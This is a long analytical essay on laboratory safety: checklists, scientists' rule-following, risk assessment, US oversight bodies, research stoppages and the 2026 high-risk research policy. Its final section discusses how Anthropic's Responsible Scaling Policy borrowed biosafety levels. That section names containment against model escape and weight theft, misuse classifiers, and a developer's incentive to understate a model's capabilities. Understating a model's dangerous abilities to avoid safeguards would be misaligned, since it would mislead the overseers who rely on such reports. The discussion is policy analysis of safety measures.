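In 2014, Urbach and colleagues reported much weaker results from 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had adopted surgical checklists under pressure from the province. Across more than 200,000 operations, deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications barely changed. These figures rule out anything like the halving of deaths seen in 2009, but the checklist could still have prevented up to about a fifth of deaths.

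Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent. They also reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but nobody checked whether teams used it carefully or just ticked the boxes without thinking.

For a checklist to work, the task has to repeat, so that the same items apply each time. Its writers have to know where the task usually goes wrong, because they can list only failures they have thought of. The task also needs a team whose members can stop each other. Surgical teams change from day to day, but their roles are stable, so everyone knows who should speak up. Finally, the work needs a natural pause before the dangerous step. Operating rooms meet all these conditions, but research laboratories often lack several.

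### What is missing in a research laboratory

Evans and Silbey show how this affects everyday work. Evans spent 17 months observing Med Laboratory, the researchers' name for a university group of 41 people who studied blood diseases and cancer. She was there about two and a half days a week, took the safety training for newcomers and followed scientists as they worked.

Procedures in the laboratory changed constantly as scientists brought in new materials, altered the ones they had, and moved between teams to learn new techniques. Rules that made sense separately could then conflict. For example, one rule required gloves for carrying cells and another banned gloves in shared spaces such as the lift, but people had to take their cells in the lift to reach one machine. The senior scientist who ran the laboratory day to day wondered whether to wear one glove to carry the cells and keep the other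 hand bare to press the button.

Some hazards were also unknown. The group had developed a virus to turn ordinary human cells into something like embryonic stem cells. It could infect people if it got through their skin, and nobody knew what it would do to them. The group had to work out its own procedures with the university's safety office, using a stricter version of BSL-2. People base checklists on past failures, and a new virus doesn't have any yet.

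Safety writers who do not know how a chemical will be used tend to warn about everything. Alice, a new doctoral student, noticed that every chemical she ordered came with advice to wear goggles and gloves. She thought most scientists would consider this excessive for 90 percent of the chemicals, but she could not tell which ones were in the other 10 percent.

Some precautions depend on skills that are hard to write down. The university's instructions for phenol chloroform, which gives off toxic vapour, told users to keep the container tightly closed. But a technician had to open dozens of tubes to add it. She had learned to hold the pipette in one hand and flick each cap open and shut with two fingers of the other, so little vapour escaped. Written instructions could describe this movement, but she needed practice to do it quickly.

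Skills passed on in person can also be forgotten. A postdoc taught another technician to dissect mouse embryos in small, separate droplets of salt solution, which produced very little waste. The technician forgot, filled the whole dish with liquid, and threw the bloody liquid into a bin meant for needles. Written instructions would probably have helped him.

Staff turnover makes both problems worse. During the 17 months, 15 of the 41 members left and were replaced, about a quarter of the group per year. Most technicians came straight from college. The National Research Council compared university laboratories to small businesses, which also tend to have high turnover. It cited a government survey in which organisations with fewer than 100 workers gave less training and did fewer inspections than larger ones. High turnover makes it harder to build a team that uses a checklist well, but it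 also makes written instructions more valuable, because newcomers cannot rely on experience.

Informal warnings work less well as a group grows. When one member of Med Laboratory began using hydrofluoric acid, which can kill on contact with skin, he showed everyone his first aid kit at a meeting. The senior scientist, who knew what was happening at his own bench but not three benches away, later decided that the laboratory had too many people to keep handling such a dangerous chemical this way.

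Another advantage in surgery is that a nurse can stop a surgeon. A researcher often prepares the materials, runs the experiment and clears up alone, so the only person who could pause the work is the one trying to finish it. Lab Manager's *Closing the Gap Between Industrial and Laboratory Safety Practices* reports on a 2012 survey of almost 2,400 people, most of them from academic laboratories. Only 7 percent said that nobody in their laboratory ever worked alone, and 35 percent said that someone did so every day.

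### How scientists decided which rules to follow

The 33 safety practices that Silbey described to the American Chemical Society came from Med Laboratory. She and Evans drew them from 230 events involving hazardous materials, and asked why scientists followed some rules strictly and ignored others. The law dealt mainly with threats to people's bodies and to the environment. The scientists also worried about contaminated experiments and colleagues they could not trust. How they treated a rule depended largely on how many of these four threats they thought were present.

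| What scientists thought was at risk | Did a legal rule apply? | What they did | Number of practices | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies, environment, experiments and trust | In some cases | Always complied | 15 | Announcing work with the virus |
| Bodies, sometimes with the environment or experiments | Yes | Decided case by case | 6 | Wearing lab coats |
| Two or three of the four, usually including trust | No | Developed their own techniques | 9 | Limiting phenol vapour |
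| Only one, mainly the environment | Yes | Complied for inspections | 3 | Keeping space clear below the ceiling |

The rule on announcing virus work closely resembled the surgical pause. Before starting, a scientist put a sign on the door and told everyone in the room. Colleagues nodded to show they had heard, and if someone did not, the scientist repeated the announcement. This simple fixed procedure worked well in an exploratory laboratory because the step stayed the same even though the experiments varied, other people were present, and it came just before the danger began.

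The scientists also made rules that no law required. Anyone new to the virus had to speak to one of two experienced postdocs before using it, and members took this as seriously as a legal rule.

The law required lab coats for most of the work, but experienced scientists wore them only for tasks they considered especially dangerous, so others could tell from a coat that someone was doing dangerous work. One postdoc knew that a colleague was handling radioactive material because the colleague never wore a coat otherwise. If everyone had worn coats all the time, people would have lost this warning.

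A scientist who puts on a coat only for known dangers has no protection from unexpected ones, which are a particular problem in exploratory work. The custom also put pressure on the least experienced people. Senior members joked that coats were for when you were cold, and Alice worried about getting a reputation as the student who always asked for a coat and glasses. The senior scientist made newcomers wear coats in the room with the most hazards, but elsewhere newcomers had a reason to act as if they could already judge when a coat was needed.

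Following the rules did not guarantee safety either. One postdoc complained about colleagues who put on all the required protective clothing to work with the virus, then carried tubes of it across the laboratory and spun them in shared centrifuges, where they could spill. He thought disinfecting properly mattered more than wearing an extra coat.

Scientists' judgement could also be poor. Sucking up liquid by mouth through a pipette had caused many of the early typhoid infections in laboratories, and the rules prohibited it. Med Laboratory still kept pipettes designed for this, and its members did not bother to hide them from inspectors, who did not usually enforce the ban.

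Evans and Silbey studied only one laboratory and did not measure whether its practices prevented injuries. Their explanation may also be partly circular. They relied on the scientists' own views of what was at risk, and someone who ignores a rule has a reason to say it protects against very little. Still, people plausibly follow a rule more carefully when breaking it could ruin their own work.

Safety and good order were closely connected in this laboratory. Nobody could see or smell a virus, so members judged the danger partly by whether their neighbours seemed careful or sloppy. Sims's *Good housekeeping* describes how safety became a more serious concern as science became more industrial and took on more exotic chemicals, organisms and radiation. Over the same period, governments extended workplace safety rules to new kinds of work. Industrial safety rules should therefore suit laboratories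 best where the work has become most like industry.

### Why biologists wanted a poster and chemists refused it

A disagreement at Eastern University, which built a new safety system after the EPA's inspection, supports this idea. Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, compared its biology and chemistry departments, which together produced about 70 percent of the campus's hazardous waste. She had not expected them to react differently, but the biologists asked for a poster of the ten most important safety rules to hang above every laboratory sink, while the chemists refused to have one. The chemists argued that each laboratory's chemicals carried different risks, and that people would ignore any precaution not on the poster.

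Biologists often bought standard kits for the steps of an experiment and repeated those steps on many samples, looking for small statistical differences. Chemists were usually trying to create a particular reaction or get more product out of it. Once they understood a reaction well enough, it could become part of a biologist's kit. The same reaction can therefore be exploratory research for a chemist and routine work for a biologist.

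Silbey gives other reasons. Chemists had been dealing with fumes and fires for centuries, and they had close ties to an industry with strict safety standards. One chemist did not want to be embarrassed when the department's students went to work at DuPont. Biology laboratories also had permanent managers and technicians who could look after safety, while chemistry laboratories relied almost entirely on students and postdocs who would soon leave.

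Turnover is probably not the main reason the chemists refused the poster, because it also increases the need for written rules, and the chemists accepted those. They had their own safety plan, training and inspection form, and a professor and a graduate student inspected each laboratory without warning twice a year. They objected to a single list for everyone. They also disliked interference from what they called the safety police, so the nature of their work was not their only motive.

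Inspectors eventually found about the same number of problems in both departments. This is weak evidence that the two approaches were equally safe, because the chemists helped inspect their own laboratories and nobody compared injuries. Silbey also surveyed safety managers at American universities. According to the 177 responses, safety practices were better established in laboratories where the chemistry department was heavily involved in safety policy, whether or not the biology department was.

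The chemists' system grew out of a 1990 federal rule called the Laboratory Standard. Earlier rules were written for industrial sites that repeated the same work. The new one required universities to write a plan to protect their researchers, but let the universities decide much of its content. Eastern's chemists used this freedom well, while most other departments there put their plans in thick binders that went unused. Texas Tech's plan followed the same standard but left out explosives.

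### Assessing the risk of each experiment

A laboratory can instead assess the risks of each experiment and choose precautions to match. The WHO made this approach the basis of the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020), and the standard American manual also recommends it. Staff first gather information about the microbe, the procedure, the equipment and the people doing the work. They estimate how likely an exposure or escape is and how bad the consequences would be, then decide which precautions would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They review the assessment when the work changes or something goes wrong.

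Earlier editions grouped microbes by risk and laboratories by biosafety level, and many people wrongly assumed that each risk group required the matching level. That could lead a laboratory to build expensive containment it did not need, or to miss the danger of an unusual procedure with a familiar microbe.

The manual combines fixed rules for common hazards with an assessment of whatever is unusual about the experiment. It sets core requirements for all laboratories, such as training, hand washing and safe handling of waste, and adds heightened measures for riskier work. A few kinds of work need maximum containment.

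The main weakness of a risk assessment is that people can assess only the dangers they recognise. The CDC scientists who sent out anthrax extracts did not know that spores could survive their chemical treatment, so they might well have written a reassuring assessment. The students at Texas Tech considered the risk, but they mistakenly believed that wetting the powder made it safe, and they would probably have written that on a form if they had filled one in.

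An assessment can reduce this problem if it states what is unknown and someone outside the group reviews it. The Texas Tech students could have written that nobody had tested more than 300 milligrams of the wet powder. A reviewer would then have had an obvious reason to ask why they needed ten grams. But this takes time and a reviewer who understands the chemistry, and a busy group can treat the form as a formality.

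Even professional assessors can be far off when they estimate risk, as the Department of Homeland Security's conflicting estimates for its Kansas laboratory showed. A small research group has less data and less time, so its numerical estimate of a new experiment's risk is likely to be little more than a guess. It can more reliably judge which of two ways of doing the experiment is safer.

Fixed rules are also easier to enforce. An inspector can see at once whether a laboratory has a working shower, but needs to understand the experiment to judge whether a risk assessment is sound. Rules are therefore most useful where expertise is scarce. But as the National Research Council pointed out, people tend to treat a minimum standard as the target.

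### Routine work and missing procedures

Much of the work in an exploratory laboratory is routine, which limits the argument against checklists. Scientists at Med Laboratory did not know how their experiments would turn out, but they used the same centrifuges, safety cabinets and waste bins every day, with standard instructions in binders and on the walls. A checklist for these tasks can work even if nobody could write one for the whole experiment.

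Some of the worst accidents also happened where people lacked basic written instructions or did not follow them. Sheharbano Sangji died at UCLA while doing a procedure that the chemical's supplier had already explained how to do safely. Federal investigators found that safety policies at Texas Tech "either did not exist or were not enforced", according to the National Research Council. Lab Manager reports that the Chemical Safety Board drew several lessons from the explosion there, including that most guidance on assessing hazards had been written for industry and did not fully suit research laboratories, and that written procedures specific to a laboratory's research are essential.

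These lessons are compatible, because a written rule does not have to describe every step. A cap on quantity, like the one at Texas Tech, applies to any compound. Med Laboratory required newcomers to talk to an experienced colleague before using the virus, whatever the experiment. In exploratory work, rules that limit quantities, require a second person or define when to stop are likely to last longer than detailed instructions, which may be out of date by the next experiment.

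Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Safe science through relational regulation*, argue that practice can never match abstract rules perfectly, and that good safety managers keep it acceptably close to them. This tolerance is sensible for labelling jars or tidying benches, where a small lapse does little harm and someone will soon notice it. It is much riskier for a limit on the quantity of explosives, because a single large batch can maim someone before anyone can correct the mistake.

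## Who can stop dangerous research, and what happens when they do?

A limit on batch size protects people only if someone can stop a group that ignores it. No single body in the United States has that power over all dangerous research. Who can intervene depends on the material, who employs the researchers and who funds the work.

### Five bodies with partial powers

| Body | What brings it in | What it can compel | What it does not reach |
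|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Possession of a listed pathogen or toxin | Registration, inspection, a halt to the work | Pathogens that are not on the list |
| Institutional biosafety committee | A proposal to use engineered genetic material | Changes to an experiment, or no experiment | Most work with unmodified pathogens, and institutions without federal research money |
| Workplace safety agencies | A complaint, a serious injury or a planned inspection | Corrections and fines | Many students, and state universities in nearly half of the states |
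| Research funders | A grant application or a broken condition | Loss of the money | Research that someone else pays for |
| U.S. Chemical Safety Board | A chemical accident that kills, seriously injures or does major damage | Documents and testimony | Infections; it cannot fine anyone or order changes |

The Federal Select Agent Program has the strongest powers, which apply regardless of who funds the research. In 2007 it suspended Texas A&M University's select agent work because the university had not reported a worker's *Brucella* infection the year before. The university later paid $1 million to settle the case. The infection became public after a campaign group obtained and released the university's records. The programme's inspectors had not discovered it.

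The programme can also stop work at the government's own laboratories. In July 2019 it halted select agent work at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The institute could not reliably decontaminate its waste water, and some staff had not followed containment procedures. It restarted part of the work that November and the rest in March 2020.

Biosafety committees can refuse to approve an experiment, but they cannot themselves penalize a researcher who runs it anyway. The institution has to act, and if it does not, the NIH can cut its funding.

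Federal workplace inspectors can fine an employer, but they need a court order to close a dangerous workplace. The fines are small for a large organisation. An explosion at a U.S. Steel plant near Pittsburgh in August 2025 killed two workers and injured 11 other people. The company's fines totalled $118,214 (Raby, 2026, *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast*). California's agency initially fined UCLA about $32,000 over Sheharbano Sangji's death. The federal agency has no authority over Texas state employees, so it could not have fined Texas Tech.

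The U.S. Chemical Safety Board does not issue citations, according to ASSP's *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026). After a gas valve ruptured while workers were flushing it, the board recommended that U.S. Steel write procedures for that task. Companies can ignore such recommendations. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) describes a company whose resin plant in Ohio exploded in 2021, killing a worker. The company did not answer the board's letters, including one that arrived after it had pleaded guilty to a federal crime over the explosion.

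The board may not exist for much longer. The law provides for five members, but the board had only two in November 2025, according to EPA OIG (2026), the inspector general's office that audits it. That is too few for a quorum, and both members' terms end in February 2027, as Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026) reports. President Trump has proposed six budgets that would close the board, according to OPB (2026). Congress rejected the first five and gave the board $14 million for the year that ended in September 2026.

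For the following year, the House's bill would cut this to $8 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. In early December 2026, Congress had still not finished its spending bills. The government was running on temporary funding set to expire on December 11 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The board has kept working and published its U.S. Steel report in August.

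The United States has no such board for laboratory infections and containment escapes. The organisation responsible or its regulator usually investigates them, although either may have contributed to the failure.

### Private laboratories and agencies that inspect themselves

In December 2022 a city code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed private laboratory with about 1,000 mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens, including HIV. The laboratory had no federal research grant, so no funder was checking its safety. Officials found no select agents, but they relied mostly on the labels, and a congressional committee later criticised the CDC for refusing to test the containers' contents.

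The laboratory was an extreme case, but a legitimate company can also work with many dangerous pathogens outside most federal biosafety rules if it takes no federal money and uses nothing on the select agent list. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out the same gap in the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The GAO, Congress's audit agency, has criticised this fragmented oversight for years. In 2009 it found that no agency was responsible for knowing how many high-containment laboratories the country had, or how many it needed. Each agency kept track only of the laboratories that mattered to its own mission.

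In 2017 the GAO also concluded that the select agent programme was not structurally independent of the laboratories it oversaw. Both agencies that run the programme, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, have laboratories registered with it. They had reduced this conflict of interest by having Agriculture inspectors lead inspections of CDC laboratories, but they had generally made such changes only after someone else raised concerns.

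In the same review, many experts and laboratory staff told the GAO that inspectors spent too long counting vials. Counting is poor protection against theft, since a thief can take a trace of bacteria from a vial and grow more, and it leaves inspectors less time to check whether people work safely.

After the 2007 escape from Pirbright, the British government ended a similar conflict by moving inspections from Defra, which funded research there, to the Health and Safety Executive. One disadvantage of an independent regulator is that many of the people who understand these pathogens best work for the agencies that study them. But those agencies can lend experts to the regulator without controlling it.

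### Los Alamos, 2004

Any of these bodies might hesitate to stop work at a large institution, but a director can also stop work at his own. On July 16, 2004, Peter Nanos, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, halted everything there except critical work. The laboratory maintains American nuclear weapons and also does research in physics, chemistry and biology. Earlier that month, two classified computer disks had seemed to be missing, and a week later a laser had partly blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. Laboratory officials believed that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened.

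GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) gives the most detailed account of the restart. Managers and federal officials sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a level of risk:

| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all had restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | Mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | November 2004 |
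| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | February 2005 |

Low-risk work restarted once supervisors had met each employee individually and staff had completed some reading and training. Groups doing riskier work had to assess their own hazards and satisfy a review board. The high-risk groups then had to undergo another, independent review. The teams found 3,477 safety and security problems but considered only 430 serious enough to fix before restarting. The laboratory also destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives that it no longer needed and moved the other 20,000 into 20 central stores.

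The Energy Department concluded that the two missing disks had never existed and that staff had only recorded bar codes for them, according to CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*. The department still considered the laboratory's control of classified material unacceptable. Linton Brooks, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that oversees Los Alamos, called the safety weaknesses "of even greater concern", Space War reported. AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005) reported that the University of California's fee for running the laboratory was cut by $5.8 million as a result.

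Nobody knows what the stand-down cost, because the laboratory did not record how much time employees spent on it. The laboratory estimated $121 million and the NNSA $370 million. Much of the difference comes from how they treated groups that had partly restarted. The GAO gives the example of a group with daily labour costs of $10,000 that spends 10 percent of its time on high-risk work. When only that work was still suspended, the laboratory counted a cost of $1,000 a day, while the NNSA still counted the full $10,000.

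The NNSA also included more of the cost of administration and support, and regarded its figure as an upper limit. If the laboratory had counted all the support costs, its estimate would have been about $155 million. Neither estimate includes the cost of fixing the 3,047 problems left for later, or of delays to research. Almost all the main programmes had caught up by September 2005, but two weapons programmes did so partly by leaving scientists less time to analyse test results.

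Many scientists were furious. Nanos had accused them of a "cowboy culture", and by late July protest bumper stickers had appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) reports that the laboratory fired four people and punished eight others. Brad Holian, a physicist who had worked there for 32 years, compared safety records in his free time during the shutdown and found that Los Alamos had done better since 2000 than comparable Energy Department laboratories. He thought that spending a day each on safety and security might have been useful, but that two months made no sense.

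Lee McAtee, who ran the laboratory's health and safety division, defended the decision in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (2005). McAtee explained that Nanos had little confidence that the laboratory had identified its own risks. This is a reasonable answer to Holian, because a laboratory can have a good accident record without knowing its hazards.

The managers' other justification, a worsening trend in incidents, was weaker. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents rose from 81 in the 2002 fiscal year to 98 in the year before the stand-down. If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The rise could also reflect better reporting.

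The stand-down uncovered real problems, but the total of 3,477 does not measure how dangerous they were, and a search of that size would find many problems at almost any large laboratory. It also did not end the accidents. In June 2005, weeks after the last activities had returned to normal, two postdocs inhaled acid vapour in a Los Alamos chemistry laboratory. One accident is weak evidence, but the GAO also reported that many employees had long regarded safety precautions as cumbersome and unnecessary. Most of them resented the shutdown, so it was unlikely to change their minds.

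### The 2014 funding pause

Funders can stop one kind of experiment in every laboratory where they pay for it, while other work there continues. In October 2014, after the CDC's accidents with anthrax and flu, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It also asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

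The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some researchers had been adapting the MERS virus to infect mice, which do not ordinarily catch it, so they could test drugs and vaccines. The wording of the pause covered this work, although a virus adapted to mice is not necessarily more dangerous to people.

The government used the pause to study the risks. The NIH commissioned the Gryphon Scientific study of how often an accident might cause a pandemic, and a federal advisory board proposed principles for deciding which experiments to fund. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them.

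The pause produced a new review procedure, but the procedure had weaknesses. The reviewers met in private, and the agency that wanted to fund an experiment still decided whether they would see it. By 2023 the agency had referred only a handful of projects, and that year the GAO found that the standard for referral was too vague.

### Fort Detrick, 2025

The NIH has a BSL-4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, separate from the Army's institute. On April 29, 2025, it ordered the facility to stop all research and let in only essential staff. It said that "personnel issues involving contract staff" had compromised the facility's safety culture. According to news reports citing unnamed officials, one researcher was accused of making a hole in another's protective equipment. The NIH also put the facility's director on leave.

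If the accusation was true, stopping the work was clearly right. People who work with Ebola and similar viruses need to trust their suits and their colleagues, and no inspection of the building could have restored that trust. But the NIH announced the halt without giving a date or conditions for reopening. Other BSL-4 laboratories could also learn little from its brief explanation, because they could not tell whether the failure lay in how the facility chose its contractors, how it handled conflicts between staff, or how long it took someone to report what had happened.

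### The policies of 2025 and 2026

A week later, on May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. The suspension was to last until a new policy was ready, for which the order allowed 120 days. The White House science office approved the policy on July 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the order, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

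The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
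- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. It does not cover purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign entity that the government considers a concern. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change from earlier policies as a move from focusing on a limited list of pathogens to focusing on the possible consequences of the research.

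The principal investigator first decides whether the policy applies and signs a statement recording that decision. If the work might lead to one of the seven outcomes, the investigator and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which investigators said the policy did not apply. This is an improvement on the 2017 system, in which outside reviewers never saw projects that nobody referred. But the funding agencies set up the review body, so it may be less independent than its title, "independent third-party review body", implies.

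An investigator whose experiment unexpectedly produces a banned outcome must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. A rule that takes effect when the result appears suits exploratory research because nobody has to predict the result. The penalty for failing to recognise a result is harder to defend. It may encourage some scientists not to measure whether a virus has become more transmissible, since they would then have nothing to report.

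The policy has little control over privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report dangerous experiments funded by other sources, but the policy only encourages them to prevent such work. Institutions with no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and may find it harder to get federal funding later if they do not. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law. The policy also does not change the select agent rules.

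In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH welcomed the first explicit ban on research that "can significantly endanger American lives". Many scientists criticized the policy, including some who had wanted stricter rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thought the policy so uncertain that it could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believed it was meant to scare people away from all infectious disease research. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that losing carefully regulated experiments could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

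The text gives Lipsitch good reason to worry. It bans dangerous gain-of-function research outright, but a footnote says people should weigh the potential medical benefits of some research against the harm. It does not explain whether a large enough benefit would exempt an experiment from the ban, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same project.

The suspensions of 2025 show how much the wording matters. Huxiu reports that agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. Tuberculosis researchers often grow drug-resistant bacteria to study how resistance develops, which may explain why so many of their projects came under suspicion. Under the policy, the suspensions continue until the review body is in place and agencies have issued their guidance to institutions. The deadlines were October 18, 2026 for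 the review body and November 17 for the guidance.

### When does a stoppage make research safer?

Nobody has compared accident rates before and after these stoppages, so the best evidence is what people did during them. To resume work, the Army's institute had to show that it could decontaminate its waste water and that staff followed procedures. The CDC lifted its 2014 ban on transfers only as each laboratory made corrections. In both cases the halt covered the work whose safety was in doubt, and the people affected knew what they had to fix.

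Los Alamos did this reasonably well for its hazardous work, but it mistakenly treated office work in much the same way. Nanos could not have known on the first day which activities were dangerous, so stopping everything briefly was defensible. But managers sorted the activities by risk within days, and 341 of the 384 were low-risk. Restarting those immediately would have let the review board concentrate on the other 43 and given most employees much less to resent.

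Resentment matters because a laboratory depends on its staff to report problems after the inspectors have left. At Los Alamos, a report of two missing disks led to a shutdown, dismissals and public insults from the director. After that, any employee who found a gap in an inventory had a good reason to keep quiet. Leaders can punish a proven cover-up without discouraging honest reporting, but they undermine it if they accuse thousands of people of a bad culture before anyone has established the facts.

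Some halts must begin before the facts are known, as at the NIH's laboratory in Fort Detrick, where waiting for proof could have put lives at risk. It is easier to keep people's trust during such a halt if someone soon explains the reason and sets conditions for restarting. For more than a year, the suspended tuberculosis projects had no review body to apply to and no final rules. During that time, the researchers had no way to show that their work was safe, and a scientist on a short contract might well have left the field.

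## How have AI developers borrowed biosafety levels, and does the borrowing fit?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for keeping its AI models from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic (2023) described the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels. The company said it would pause its work if its models improved faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place.

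In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment and stopped defining higher levels. Its reasons included competition between companies and the poor fit between fixed levels and a technology that keeps changing.

### How the levels worked

Biologists choose a biosafety level according to the microbe and what they plan to do with it, whereas Anthropic chose an AI Safety Level according to what a model could do. It planned to test its models regularly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold needed the next level's safeguards as well as those of the level below.

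| Level in 2023 | What the model can do | Protection against theft and escape | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic, like a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Defences against opportunistic thieves | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or acts autonomously at a low level | Defences that would stop most criminals and make theft expensive for a state | Intensive testing by experts, automatic detection of misuse |
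| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic separated containment measures from deployment measures. Containment measures dealt with the danger of merely having a powerful model, which might escape during internal use or which someone might steal by copying its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Deployment measures dealt with what people might do with a model once they could use it.

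Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 and promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the UK government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Anthropic loosened the system well before 2026. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new dangers. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below because, it said, dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. For example, a model may be dangerous in biology long before it can automate AI research.

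Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the company's policy, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

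Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required, at a minimum, security against theft by governments for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 3.0 only recommends this security to the industry.

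Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky gave a more practical reason. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect such models from governments by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting them so tightly that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either unilaterally. He said a long voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

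The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to misjudge its own models and not declare that one had crossed a threshold, because crossing it would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

### What remains of the levels

The policy has changed four more times since February. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, explains that the company still uses ASLs to describe its existing safeguards, but no longer to define what future models will need, because it found lists of specific controls "overly rigid". It prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its system is safe.

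Anthropic has promised to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. For more advanced models, the company relies mainly on publishing its reasoning. It issues a report on its models' risks every three to six months and keeps a public list of safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments.

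One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, but Anthropic also chose the goal and judged the result.

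The policy still requires delays in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The other is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

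Although Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment, it can still pause when its policy does not require it, and it has done so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. But the 2023 commitment also covered training, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

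Biosafety experts had made a similar change in the World Health Organization's 2020 laboratory manual, which bases precautions on an assessment of each experiment. Replacing fixed levels with a reasoned argument is therefore compatible with good biosafety practice, but dropping the promise to stop if the argument fails is not. A risk assessment can't protect people if the work goes ahead regardless of the result.

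### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund published one of the more detailed outside assessments, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. At first they disliked the new version. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting to high risk in a report would cause less of a scandal than breaking a promise. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, and some might now weaken theirs.

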